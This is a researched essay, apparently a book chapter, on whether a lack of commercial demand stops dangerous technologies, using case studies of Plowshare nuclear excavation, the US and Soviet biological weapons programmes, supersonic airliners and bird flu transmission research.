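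The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, and the explosion vaporised an island in the Pacific. Truman may have been wrong to approve the weapon. York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, came to think in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers who opposed it had been basically correct. But even if the decision was a mistake, it gives no reason to rely on a lack of commercial demand to stop dangerous weapons from being built. Eminent scientists and most of the commission opposed the bomb on grounds far more serious than a lack of customers, and the government still built it within three years.

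### Trying to sell nuclear explosions

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission approved a programme on peaceful uses of nuclear explosives in June 1957 and announced it a year later as Project Plowshare. The plan was to use explosions to dig canals and harbours, cut passes through mountains, and break up underground rock that held gas or oil. Between December 1961 and May 1973, the United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests with 35 detonations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. More than half of the tests were for developing explosives suited to this work.

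In 1964 the commission published projected charges for companies that wanted to study the idea. An explosive with the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT would cost $350,000, and one with the energy of 2 million tons would cost $600,000. A customer would get 200 times the energy for less than twice the price, which helps explain why the planners were drawn to enormous projects.

None of the large digging projects went ahead. A 1962 test called Sedan showed that a nuclear explosion could move earth, leaving a crater 390 metres across. But the commission cancelled a planned harbour in Alaska after years of environmental studies and technical problems. A joint feasibility study for a harbour in Australia stopped in 1969 because the economic case was too weak. In 1970 an official commission on a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific said it was confident that nuclear excavation would be useful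 some day, but advised the government not to base any present decision on it. The *Summary of U.S. PNE experience*, a Livermore review of the American programme, concludes that nobody had shown large-scale nuclear excavation to be technically or economically feasible.

But excavation also faced a legal obstacle, so it is an imperfect test of demand. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it, and blasting a canal through Central America would have been hard to do within that limit.

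Natural gas is a better test because the explosions took place deep underground and industry was interested from the start. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* describes how the El Paso Natural Gas Company wrote to the laboratory shortly after the programme began, asking whether nuclear explosives could increase gas production. Ten years later the company took part in the first trial, which aimed to fracture rock that held gas too tightly for an ordinary well to extract much.

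There were three trials:

| Trial | Date and place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy | December 1967, New Mexico | Production rose six to eight times, but the gas contained too much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen |
| Rulison | September 1969, Colorado | Gas with similar quality problems |
| Rio Blanco | May 1973, Colorado | An acceptably clean explosive, by Livermore's account, but little gas |

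Accounts of the last trial differ. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rio Blanco Nuclear Test Site, Colorado* describes the gas as too radioactive to sell. Whichever account is right, none of the three trials produced gas that was both plentiful and clean enough to market.

By 1974 the gas trials had cost about $82 million. The Department of Energy's history cites an estimate that 25 years of producing all the gas engineers thought they could recover would return only 15 to 40 per cent of that, or roughly $12 million to $33 million. Meanwhile, companies were developing hydraulic fracturing, which breaks the rock with pressurized fluid and leaves no tritium in the gas.

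State agencies in Colorado and elsewhere in the West also worried about contaminated gas, and people living near the sites opposed the burning of radioactive gas at the wells. In March 1970 a federal judge ruled that the burning at Rulison posed no threat to public health, but the ruling did not win the programme public support. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the public would not have accepted any level of radioactivity. Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's nuclear fracking legacy* traces a tradition of environmental activism in the region, including a citizens' initiative, back to the two Colorado explosions.

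Congress was unlikely ever to approve a commercial venture on these terms. The Department of Energy dates the end of Plowshare to June 1975, while Livermore says it officially ended in 1977. The program's last test, Rio Blanco, took place before both dates.

Plowshare never had a paying customer for a finished project, but it lasted well over a decade and set off 35 nuclear explosives because the government paid for most of the development. The poor market eventually ended the programme, but only after it had used public money to carry out the trials.

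### The Soviet civil programme

The Soviet Union had a similar programme that went much further. Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* reports 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 explosives for some 13 applications. More than half of the explosions either created cavities in salt to store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas, or sent shock waves through the ground so that geologists could study its deep structure.

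Underground storage allows a particularly close comparison between the American and Soviet programs. In 1967, Plowshare's planners proposed a nuclear explosion in Pennsylvania to create storage for natural gas, but it never took place. Soviet engineers repeatedly used nuclear explosions to build underground storage.

In the Soviet planned economy, the state supplied the explosives, owned the gas industry and decided which results counted as useful. No company had to expect a profit, and households could not choose a supplier that avoided nuclear explosives. The state could therefore keep a civil use going without a market. But Soviet citizens also had far less chance than Americans to protest, sue or vote against the programme, so comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of a lack of customers from the effect of the public's ability to object. Soviet engineers also concentrated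 on different jobs, so their larger total does not prove that the American gas trials would have succeeded with more patience.

### Why the weapons survived

The American programmes are closer to a controlled comparison. The same commission ran both, and Livermore worked on both using the same science. The designs were so alike that the commission kept the early Plowshare work secret. While the commission looked for customers for the civil programme, the arsenal grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961 (Schwartz, 1998, *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*). It peaked at 32,193 warheads in 1966, the year before Gasbuggy (Brookings, *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons*). The United States kept testing weapons until 1992, long after it had given up on using nuclear explosions to extract gas.

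Plowshare and nuclear weapons differed in more than their buyers. Tritium is a much bigger drawback in household gas than in a warhead that everyone hopes will stay in storage. Plowshare also had good substitutes, since gas companies could drill elsewhere or use hydraulic fracturing, whereas American leaders did not believe that any conventional weapon could replace a nuclear one. Both points help explain why Plowshare lacked customers, but they also mean that it failed partly because it was a poor product, even though people wanted gas.

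Public worry about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty, which moved American weapons tests underground but did not end them. Public opposition to Plowshare helped end the programme altogether. This contrast suggests that protest is more effective against a project that has no determined buyer.

The lack of customers kept the commercial use of nuclear explosives from spreading, but it had no effect on whether the explosives existed. The government already had nuclear weapons, which posed most of the danger, when Plowshare began, and it still had them when the programme ended.

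State funding also has limits. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent $7 billion, in 1996 prices, trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, but never produced one. In the mid-1950s the army asked for 151,000 warheads, several times more than the whole country ever had at once, and was refused. In 1964 the government stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons because it had a huge surplus.

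But a military buyer may also keep paying for weapons that seem poor value. Schwartz writes that the army sought nuclear weapons largely to win back a share of the budget from the air force, and began to think about how to use them only after deploying them. War games then suggested that fighting a nuclear-armed enemy with nuclear weapons would cost more than fighting with conventional forces, because the army would need so many reserves to replace casualties and so many medical staff to treat them. The army still kept nuclear weapons until 1991.

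### Whether the war was a special case

One objection is that the Manhattan Project happened during a world war, when governments spend money they otherwise would not. The war budget was about 150 times the project's cost, which made an expensive gamble easier to accept. If only a world war can make a state pay for such a weapon, the case is weak evidence about ordinary times.

Later history is strong evidence against this. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb almost five months before the Korean War began. In 1953, during that war, the government committed nearly as much money to producing nuclear materials as it had spent on the Manhattan Project, although officials knew the new plants could not produce any in time to affect the fighting. Schwartz and his colleagues estimate that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, including the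 aircraft and missiles that carried them. The Manhattan Project accounted for $20 billion of that, less than half of 1 per cent.

Other governments made the same choice. Back from the Brink's *A Beginner's Guide to Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists nine countries with a total of 12,241 nuclear weapons, and eight of the nine acquired their first after the Second World War. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

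A narrower form of the objection still holds. The Cold War was an unusual kind of peace, and nearly every argument for the hydrogen bomb depended on the Soviet Union. Without a feared rival, the advisers who opposed it might have prevailed. The first atomic bomb may also have required the war in a way that later ones did not, since every later government knew from Hiroshima that such a weapon could work. It is impossible to know whether a government at peace would have risked $2 billion to find that out.

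## Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

Biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops, had no private customers in the United States or the Soviet Union, but both governments paid for them for decades. There was still no commercial demand in either country when, within about two years of each other, the American government gave up the weapons and the Soviet government approved a huge expansion of its program.

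### Nixon's renunciation

The American programme was about 25 years old in 1969. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, it had only just reached fruition when President Richard Nixon decided to end it.

The declassified records listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* begin with a memorandum from Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who wanted an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then recommended a full study. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said there had been no such review for more than 15 years and the programmes' objectives were no longer clear. The study took six months and involved every relevant agency.

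The US government concluded that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. It already had an enormous nuclear arsenal to deter attacks, and the effects of a deliberate epidemic would be hard to predict or control. Officials also worried about hostile states acquiring cheap weapons. A country that leads in expensive weapons gains little by helping to perfect a cheap alternative that weaker countries could copy.

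Politics also favoured giving up biological weapons. Critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Congress had started asking questions. A 1969 comment reproduced in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, credits Representative Richard McCarthy with raising major questions of public policy. It also contains a complaint that since 1964 nobody outside the government had been able to work out what these weapons cost, because the research money was scattered through the defence budget under uninformative descriptions. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, presented the decision as a disarmament initiative.

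Nixon announced the US ban on biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to refer separately to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme instead of "chemical and biological warfare". Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. The government destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities but continued research on defences against biological attack.

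The American programme ended because the government, its only buyer, decided the weapons weren't worth having. This may be one advantage of relying on a single funder, since no other customers can keep the technology going after the funder changes its mind.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy at the time and that no other country had such a programme. At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion.

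Soviet diplomats were then negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain had proposed the treaty, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then signed it in April 1972. It came into force in March 1975, and from then on the Soviet programme violated it. Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The final treaty did not provide for inspections, but historians disagree about whether the draft did.

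Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain why the Soviet government did the opposite of the American one. The evidence on motives is thin because the Soviet documents from the time of the decision are still classified and the officers in charge have never spoken openly. Zilinskas relies heavily on scientists from the programme's civilian side, who weren't cleared to know how their superiors made decisions.

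Most of these scientists named Yuri Ovchinnikov as the main influence. He was a biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. He knew that Soviet biology was falling behind the West in genetic engineering and needed a lot of money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas doesn't know whether the quotation is genuine, but several former colleagues said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and distribute research funds.

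If they were right, weak demand for medicines made the weapons programme more likely. Biologists who wanted modern laboratories turned to the military because it was the most likely to fund them. This possibility weakens the hope that a lack of civilian money will keep researchers away from dangerous work.

Ovchinnikov's main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons programme. In the late 1960s, some of Smirnov's colleagues in the Ministry of Defence thought that the existing programme was achieving little and that the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Much the same arguments prevailed in Washington. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered his colleagues by claiming that the Americans had secretly moved their programme into companies and universities.

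American intelligence had encouraged that belief. Leitenberg describes an operation in which the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information. After November 1969, they also claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, and they ended the operation only in mid-1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a narrower suggestion from his book with Zilinskas, that the false stories may have led the Soviet Union to produce more anthrax.

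### Biopreparat

Much of the expanded programme operated under Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in 1973 as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. It secretly directed weapons research outside the armed forces. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making medicines and food supplements by similar methods, so the cover story was believable. Biopreparat also made real products. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it was responsible for most Soviet biotechnology production by the 1980s, and its staff split their work about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes.

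Estimates of the Soviet programme's size differ widely, and the larger ones come from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up more than half of the programme. *Biological Weapons* (2000), by the US government's audit office, GAO, cites Biopreparat's former deputy chief for a total of 60,000 people at about 50 institutes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses his figures to reach a total of about 70,000. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including only about 9,000 scientists and engineers. FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives a much lower total of 25,000 to 32,000.

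Alibek's numbers may be unreliable. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that his most sensational research findings had not survived review by specialists and that, by his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or organisations that hired him. But other evidence also points to a very large programme. An official at an international science centre in Moscow told GAO in 2000 that there might still be 5,000 senior weapons scientists and another 10,000 people with relevant skills.

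None of these accounts gives a total budget, but GAO reports that the Soviet Ministry of Defence built one animal breeding and testing centre for $18 million in 1989.

### The Sverdlovsk accident

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, because maintenance workers had not replaced an air filter. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that at least 80 people fell ill and at least 68 died, while UTMB, a medical school in Texas, puts the deaths at 66 or more. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

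The first report abroad appeared six months later in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back through satellite images and intercepted communications and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site. In October 1979 the CIA still thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons accident, but within months it considered the circumstantial case compelling.

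The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical because the sources were mostly second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped to investigate another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 he called the Soviet account of the meat "completely plausible".

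Meselson changed his mind after the Russian government let him visit in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), his team's paper in *Science*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, in line with the wind just before the outbreak, and that livestock had died further along the same line. This pattern established that the anthrax came from the facility. Meselson still thought the amount released might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the treaty allows, while American intelligence analysts believed it was far larger.

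The accident did not end the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had arranged an order to scrap the production site, but that the work had moved to another region.

### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Outsiders learned the programme's real scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Even the Reagan administration, which had accused the Soviet Union of cheating throughout the 1980s, had understated the problem.

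In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet documents on what happened next. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea. The American and British ambassadors protested formally in May. (Leitenberg dates the protest to March, but Hoffman has a Soviet official's notes of the meeting.) The day after the protest, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading account of the programme.

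Western leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it.

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted to President George Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He repeated this publicly in May. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said one reason was that nobody had asked him. He banned the programme by decree but left in place the officers who had run it. In September 1992 Russia promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996.

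The loss of money did more damage to the civilian side. Russia cut funding for Biopreparat's institutes after renouncing the programme, and the six that GAO visited in 1999 had lost up to half their staff. Iran reportedly offered scientists as much as $5,000 a month, more than many of them earned in a year, and at least five are said to have gone there. The United States spent about $20 million on joint research between 1994 and 1999, partly to discourage more than 2,200 former weapons workers from selling their skills. Leitenberg believes that almost no weapons expertise or material spread abroad. Still, a state that stops funding dangerous work may have to support its former weapons scientists in other jobs.

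### Why the governments chose differently

Both governments had nuclear arsenals, but they judged the military value of biological weapons differently. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet generals, who believed the United States was ahead in the early 1970s, hoped for an advantage in a war with the Americans or China. It is doubtful that they gained much, since Leitenberg found that the Soviet weapons could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

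Few Soviet officials could challenge the generals' case. The Politburo largely left weapons decisions to the military, and the biological programme was even more secret than the nuclear one. In the United States, several agencies took part in the review, and members of Congress could at least ask questions. Soviet secrecy also reduced the weapons' military value, because they could not deter a country that did not know about them.

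The treaty cannot explain either choice, since both governments had decided before they signed it. Its lack of inspections mattered later, because it let the Soviet Union appear to have given up biological weapons while continuing to build them. Zilinskas lists the good prospects for secrecy among the reasons the Soviet Union went ahead. With only two countries, which also differed in almost every other way, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

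### What outsiders could tell

An observer who assumed that nobody makes weapons without customers would have been right about the United States after it had destroyed its stocks, but wrong about the Soviet Union. The lack of a market for biological weapons is almost no evidence of whether a state is secretly making them, because nobody would be selling them in either case. Someone who thought a secret programme was as likely as not should still think so after checking the market.

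Looking at Biopreparat's business would have misled an outsider, who could have found a genuine commercial reason for nearly everything visible. Biopreparat sold ordinary biotechnology products, and much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

Soviet observers made the opposite mistake, believing that the United States was still making biological weapons. The American government let journalists watch it destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, though its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the American program continued, so the Soviet Union had to make biological weapons too.

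Visits with more access can help show whether a country is developing biological weapons, although they may not settle the question. American and British experts who toured Soviet sites in January 1991 came away more suspicious. In 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreigners, and Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether they were continuing weapons work.

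## Supersonic airliners and national prestige

Armies paid for nuclear and biological weapons because they expected to use them or to deter an enemy with them. Governments also pay for technology to impress people, and supersonic airliners, which carry passengers faster than sound, are a good test of how strong that motive is. These aircraft were noisy, burned a great deal of fuel and sometimes crashed, but they were never a catastrophic danger. In the 1960s the British and French governments jointly funded one project, and the Soviet and American governments each funded their own, although all three had poor commercial prospects. Only the British-French and Soviet projects produced an aircraft.

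### The decision to build Concorde

In March 1959 a British committee of aircraft companies and government researchers recommended building an airliner that could carry about 150 people across the Atlantic at 1,200 miles an hour or more. Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, follows the argument through the Cabinet papers. The finance minister, Selwyn Lloyd, tried to have the project abandoned in June 1961. A year later another Treasury minister, Henry Brooke, told colleagues that he didn't think it was commercially viable. He also worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline that was meant to fly the aircraft, would invest their own money. The government overcame BOAC's reluctance by underwriting its commitment until early test flights showed whether the aircraft suited the airline.

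In November 1962 the ministers who had studied the proposal for a supersonic airliner told the Cabinet that it could not be justified on normal economic grounds. They also described it as a chance to "enhance British and French prestige", and some feared that Britain would have to stop building large airliners altogether if it stayed out. They estimated that development would cost £150 million to £170 million. The aviation minister, Julian Amery, reported that at least 150 to 170 aircraft could be sold, and the Cabinet agreed to go ahead. According to FlightGlobal's *Supersonic Decision*, the reasoning at the time was that a supersonic airliner was certain to come "despite doubts about its commercial and economic wisdom", so Britain had to build one or drop out.

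Prestige wasn't the only motive. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) traces the agreement mainly to diplomacy, after the United States had declined to become Britain's partner. Britain was also trying to join the European Economic Community and wanted French goodwill. The fear of dropping out was partly commercial too, since it assumed that a market might exist. Still, ministers approved the project after hearing that the expected sales did not justify it.

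### A treaty with no exit clause

Amery signed the treaty with France on 29 November 1962. The UK government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has only seven articles. They divide the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally, and none allows either country to leave. The text contains no penalties for cancellation, although some accounts mention heavy ones. A minister confirmed in Parliament that the treaty "does not contain a break clause" (Hansard, 1973).

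Members of Parliament raised the risks of weak sales and rising costs on the day of the signing. According to Hansard (1962), one asked whom the government expected to sell the aircraft to and how many it had to sell to break even. Amery gave no number and said the answer depended on whether there were rivals. Another member pointed out that the Seaslug missile had been estimated at £1.5 million and had ended up costing £40 million. Amery replied that his figures were the most realistic that months of research and argument could produce, and a third member objected that the same had been true of the other estimates.

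By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, roughly 9 to 14 times the 1962 estimate. Prices roughly tripled over those years, so after inflation the cost had still grown about threefold or more.

Two British governments looked for a way to leave the Concorde project. The Labour government that took office in October 1964 announced cuts to "prestige projects" and told France that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, but France would not cancel. According to Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, when a Conservative government took up the question in 1970, the attorney-general warned that France might take Britain to the International Court and win damages of £40 million to £230 million. The Cabinet secretary advised that, even if ministers ignored the money already spent, they should expect to lose whatever they spent next. Edward Heath, the prime minister, continued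 with Concorde, largely because he didn't want a quarrel with France while Britain was negotiating to join the EEC. Sakade concludes that paying damages would have been cheaper.

A government that builds something for prestige may keep funding it for other reasons after losing faith in it. Britain's reasons were a treaty and a separate negotiation, neither related to whether passengers wanted to fly faster.

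### The airlines withdraw

Airlines had taken out options on 74 Concordes, which reserved places in the queue without obliging them to buy. On 31 January 1973 Pan Am, the leading American airline, announced that it would not use its options. Others soon did the same, until only BOAC and Air France had firm commitments. A memorandum to the British prime minister the following year attributed the aircraft's poor prospects to environmental objections, the new wide-bodied jets and the energy crisis. A full Boeing 747, one of those jets, could carry each passenger almost three times as far as Concorde on a gallon of fuel.

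By May 1974 the manufacturers had built or were building 16 production Concordes, and five of them had no buyer. British Airways expected to lose £110 million over ten years by flying Concorde. Harold Wilson's new Labour government wanted to cancel the programme, but the French government wanted three more aircraft. British diplomats thought that Georges Pompidou, the French president until that spring, had seen cancellation as a blow to France's prestige and his own. French ministers also worried about jobs in Toulouse, where much of the country's aircraft industry was based. In July the two governments agreed to build only the 16.

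Four earlier development aircraft brought the total number of Concordes built to 20. Air France and British Airways began flying them in January 1976 and eventually flew seven each. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just after take-off, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

### The Soviet and American projects

The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The date suggests that being first mattered a lot. In June 1973 one broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, began using the aircraft in December 1975 but did not carry passengers on it until November 1977. Passenger service ended in 1978 after another crash that May. The Soviet Union didn't need to make a profit from the Tu-144,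 and it finished 15 of them and started a sixteenth, but it still gave up passenger flights within about a year.

The United States joined the race because of Concorde. In the spring of 1963 Pan Am was considering ordering the European aircraft, and in June President John F. Kennedy committed the country to building its own. Sakade describes the goal as keeping America's technological lead, and thinks Kennedy was especially determined not to lose to the French president, Charles de Gaulle. Boeing won the contract in December 1966 with a design that would carry 250 to 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound.

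The government had meanwhile tested whether Americans would tolerate sonic booms, the thunder-like noise that people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that military aircraft produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City during six months of 1964. The tests provoked a hostile reaction that helped turn the country against supersonic airliners.

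On 24 March 1971 Congress voted to stop funding the American aircraft, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Sakade attributes the vote largely to environmental concerns. Opponents objected to the sonic booms and feared damage to the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They could also cite the airlines' doubts, raised from the start, about whether the aircraft would ever make money. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

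### Why the American aircraft was never built

| Aircraft | Airline options | First flight | Number built | Passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 74 | March 1969 | 20 | 1976–2003 |
| Tu-144 | Not sold this way | December 1968 | 16, one unfinished | 1977–1978 |
| Boeing 2707 | 122 | Never flew | None | None |

Airlines held far more options on Boeing's aircraft than on Concorde, but Congress cancelled Boeing's project while the two European governments continued theirs. Options are a crude measure of demand, because airlines could drop them and may have taken them mainly to avoid falling behind rivals. Even so, the difference makes it hard to argue that Boeing's project ended because it had a worse market than Concorde.

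Politics and timing explain the difference better. Congress could end the American project with one vote, while Britain was bound by treaty and could not cancel Concorde without France's agreement. The American public could also press its opposition directly on the people who controlled the money. By March 1971 both Concorde prototypes had been flying for almost two years, so cancelling the project would have meant scrapping working aircraft.

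Sakade writes that after the vote, the United States pressed Britain to cancel Concorde as well, partly to save face. The pressure failed, but a government that has given up a prestige project has a reason to want its rivals to give up theirs, which may be useful to anyone trying to negotiate a shared halt.

### Building the first one and building many

Most of the prestige comes from being first and showing people the result. The first supersonic airliner was news around the world, but a fiftieth would have impressed few people. Countries seeking prestige therefore have good reason to fund development but little reason to fund mass production.

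Suppose development costs *F*, each aircraft costs *c* to build and sells for *p*, and the government values the prestige of having the first one at *V*. The government will build the first if *V* + *p* is greater than *F* + *c*, which can be true even if *p* is zero. Once it has the prestige, another aircraft is worth building only if *p* is greater than *c*, which depends on what customers will pay.

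Concorde roughly fits this pattern. The governments paid for development but stopped at 20 aircraft, although Amery had expected to sell at least 150. By 1977 one Concorde cost about £23 million, while the programme had cost more than £100 million for each of the 14 aircraft that airlines flew. The limit isn't strict, since France wanted three more. A national airline that flies the aircraft every day keeps demonstrating it to the public, and jobs give politicians another reason to keep a factory open.

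For supersonic airliners, the limit protected the public quite well, because the harm grew with the number of flights, which depended on airlines. Fourteen aircraft flying faster than sound almost entirely over the sea disturbed far fewer people than several hundred crossing continents would have.

A lack of commercial demand gives much less protection against something that is dangerous as soon as one example exists, such as a new pathogen. A pathogen can start an epidemic without being manufactured in quantity, so it doesn't matter that a funder interested in prestige would never have paid for a factory.

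Cheap copying also weakens the limit. An airliner is expensive to copy even for someone who knows how it works. Britain gave the French government its committee's confidential report on supersonic airliners at an early stage, but building one still required factories, engines and years of testing. For software, the cost of copying, *c*, is close to zero. Whoever pays for the first version of an AI system, perhaps to beat a champion at a board game or prove a famous theorem, has also paid most of the cost of every later copy. Running the copies still takes computers, but anyone who obtains the files can skip the development. A lack of customers therefore does little to limit the spread, because anyone with a modest reason to want a copy can afford one.

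### The revival of supersonic flight

For more than 20 years after Concorde retired, no supersonic airliner replaced it. Companies and governments are now trying again. On 10 February 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The pilot used Mach cutoff, which means flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves away from the surface. This works only in suitable atmospheric conditions.

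In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. A year later, the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. Airlines could fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. NASA researchers have compared the low rumble that can remain after a successful Mach cutoff to background street noise. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes that Congress is also considering a supersonic aviation bill.

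NASA is trying to soften the boom instead. The shape of its X-59 test aircraft, which flew in March 2026, should reduce the boom to a "thump", according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). The FAA's proposed rule would not allow thumps above the new limit, because the agency wants more research first.

None of this proves that a supersonic airliner can now make money. The FAA aims to finish its noise standards by mid-2027, but it still has to write rules on noise around airports. It doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new design because of this proposal alone. Prestige is also a motive again, since Trump's order is titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight".

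But the revival shows that a commercial failure need not discourage people forever. Concorde's losses did not prevent a new company from trying, and engineers have found a way around one of the main objections to the old aircraft. It is harder to say how much weak demand contributed to the long gap, because the ban on supersonic flight over land removed many of the most useful routes. The regulators who wrote that ban in 1973 thought it might not be permanent, because aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. They allowed special permits so that somebody could demonstrate this, and Boom Supersonic made its 2025 flight under one of them.

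## Bird flu experiments and mirror bacteria

Research agencies also pay for dangerous work without expecting sales. They fund scientists to answer questions, and sometimes the scientists have to make something dangerous to do so. Two lines of biology relied on such grants and had no buyers waiting for a product, but they turned out differently. By 2011 two teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals, and they published their results in 2012. Researchers in several countries also began working toward bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, but many of the leading ones had given up that goal by the end of 2024, long before anyone could have reached it.

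### Making bird flu spread between mammals

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mostly infects birds. By the end of 2011, health authorities knew of nearly 600 people who had caught it since 2003, and almost 60 per cent of them had died. The true death rate may have been lower, since mild cases can go unnoticed. The virus very rarely passed from one person to another. Some virologists thought it would never spread easily among people, because it had circulated for years without doing so. Others feared that it needed only a few genetic changes to start a pandemic.

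Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to find out who was right. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported both. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference that his team had produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's team had a similar result.

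The dispute that followed was mainly about publication. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. The US board reviewed revised papers in March and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

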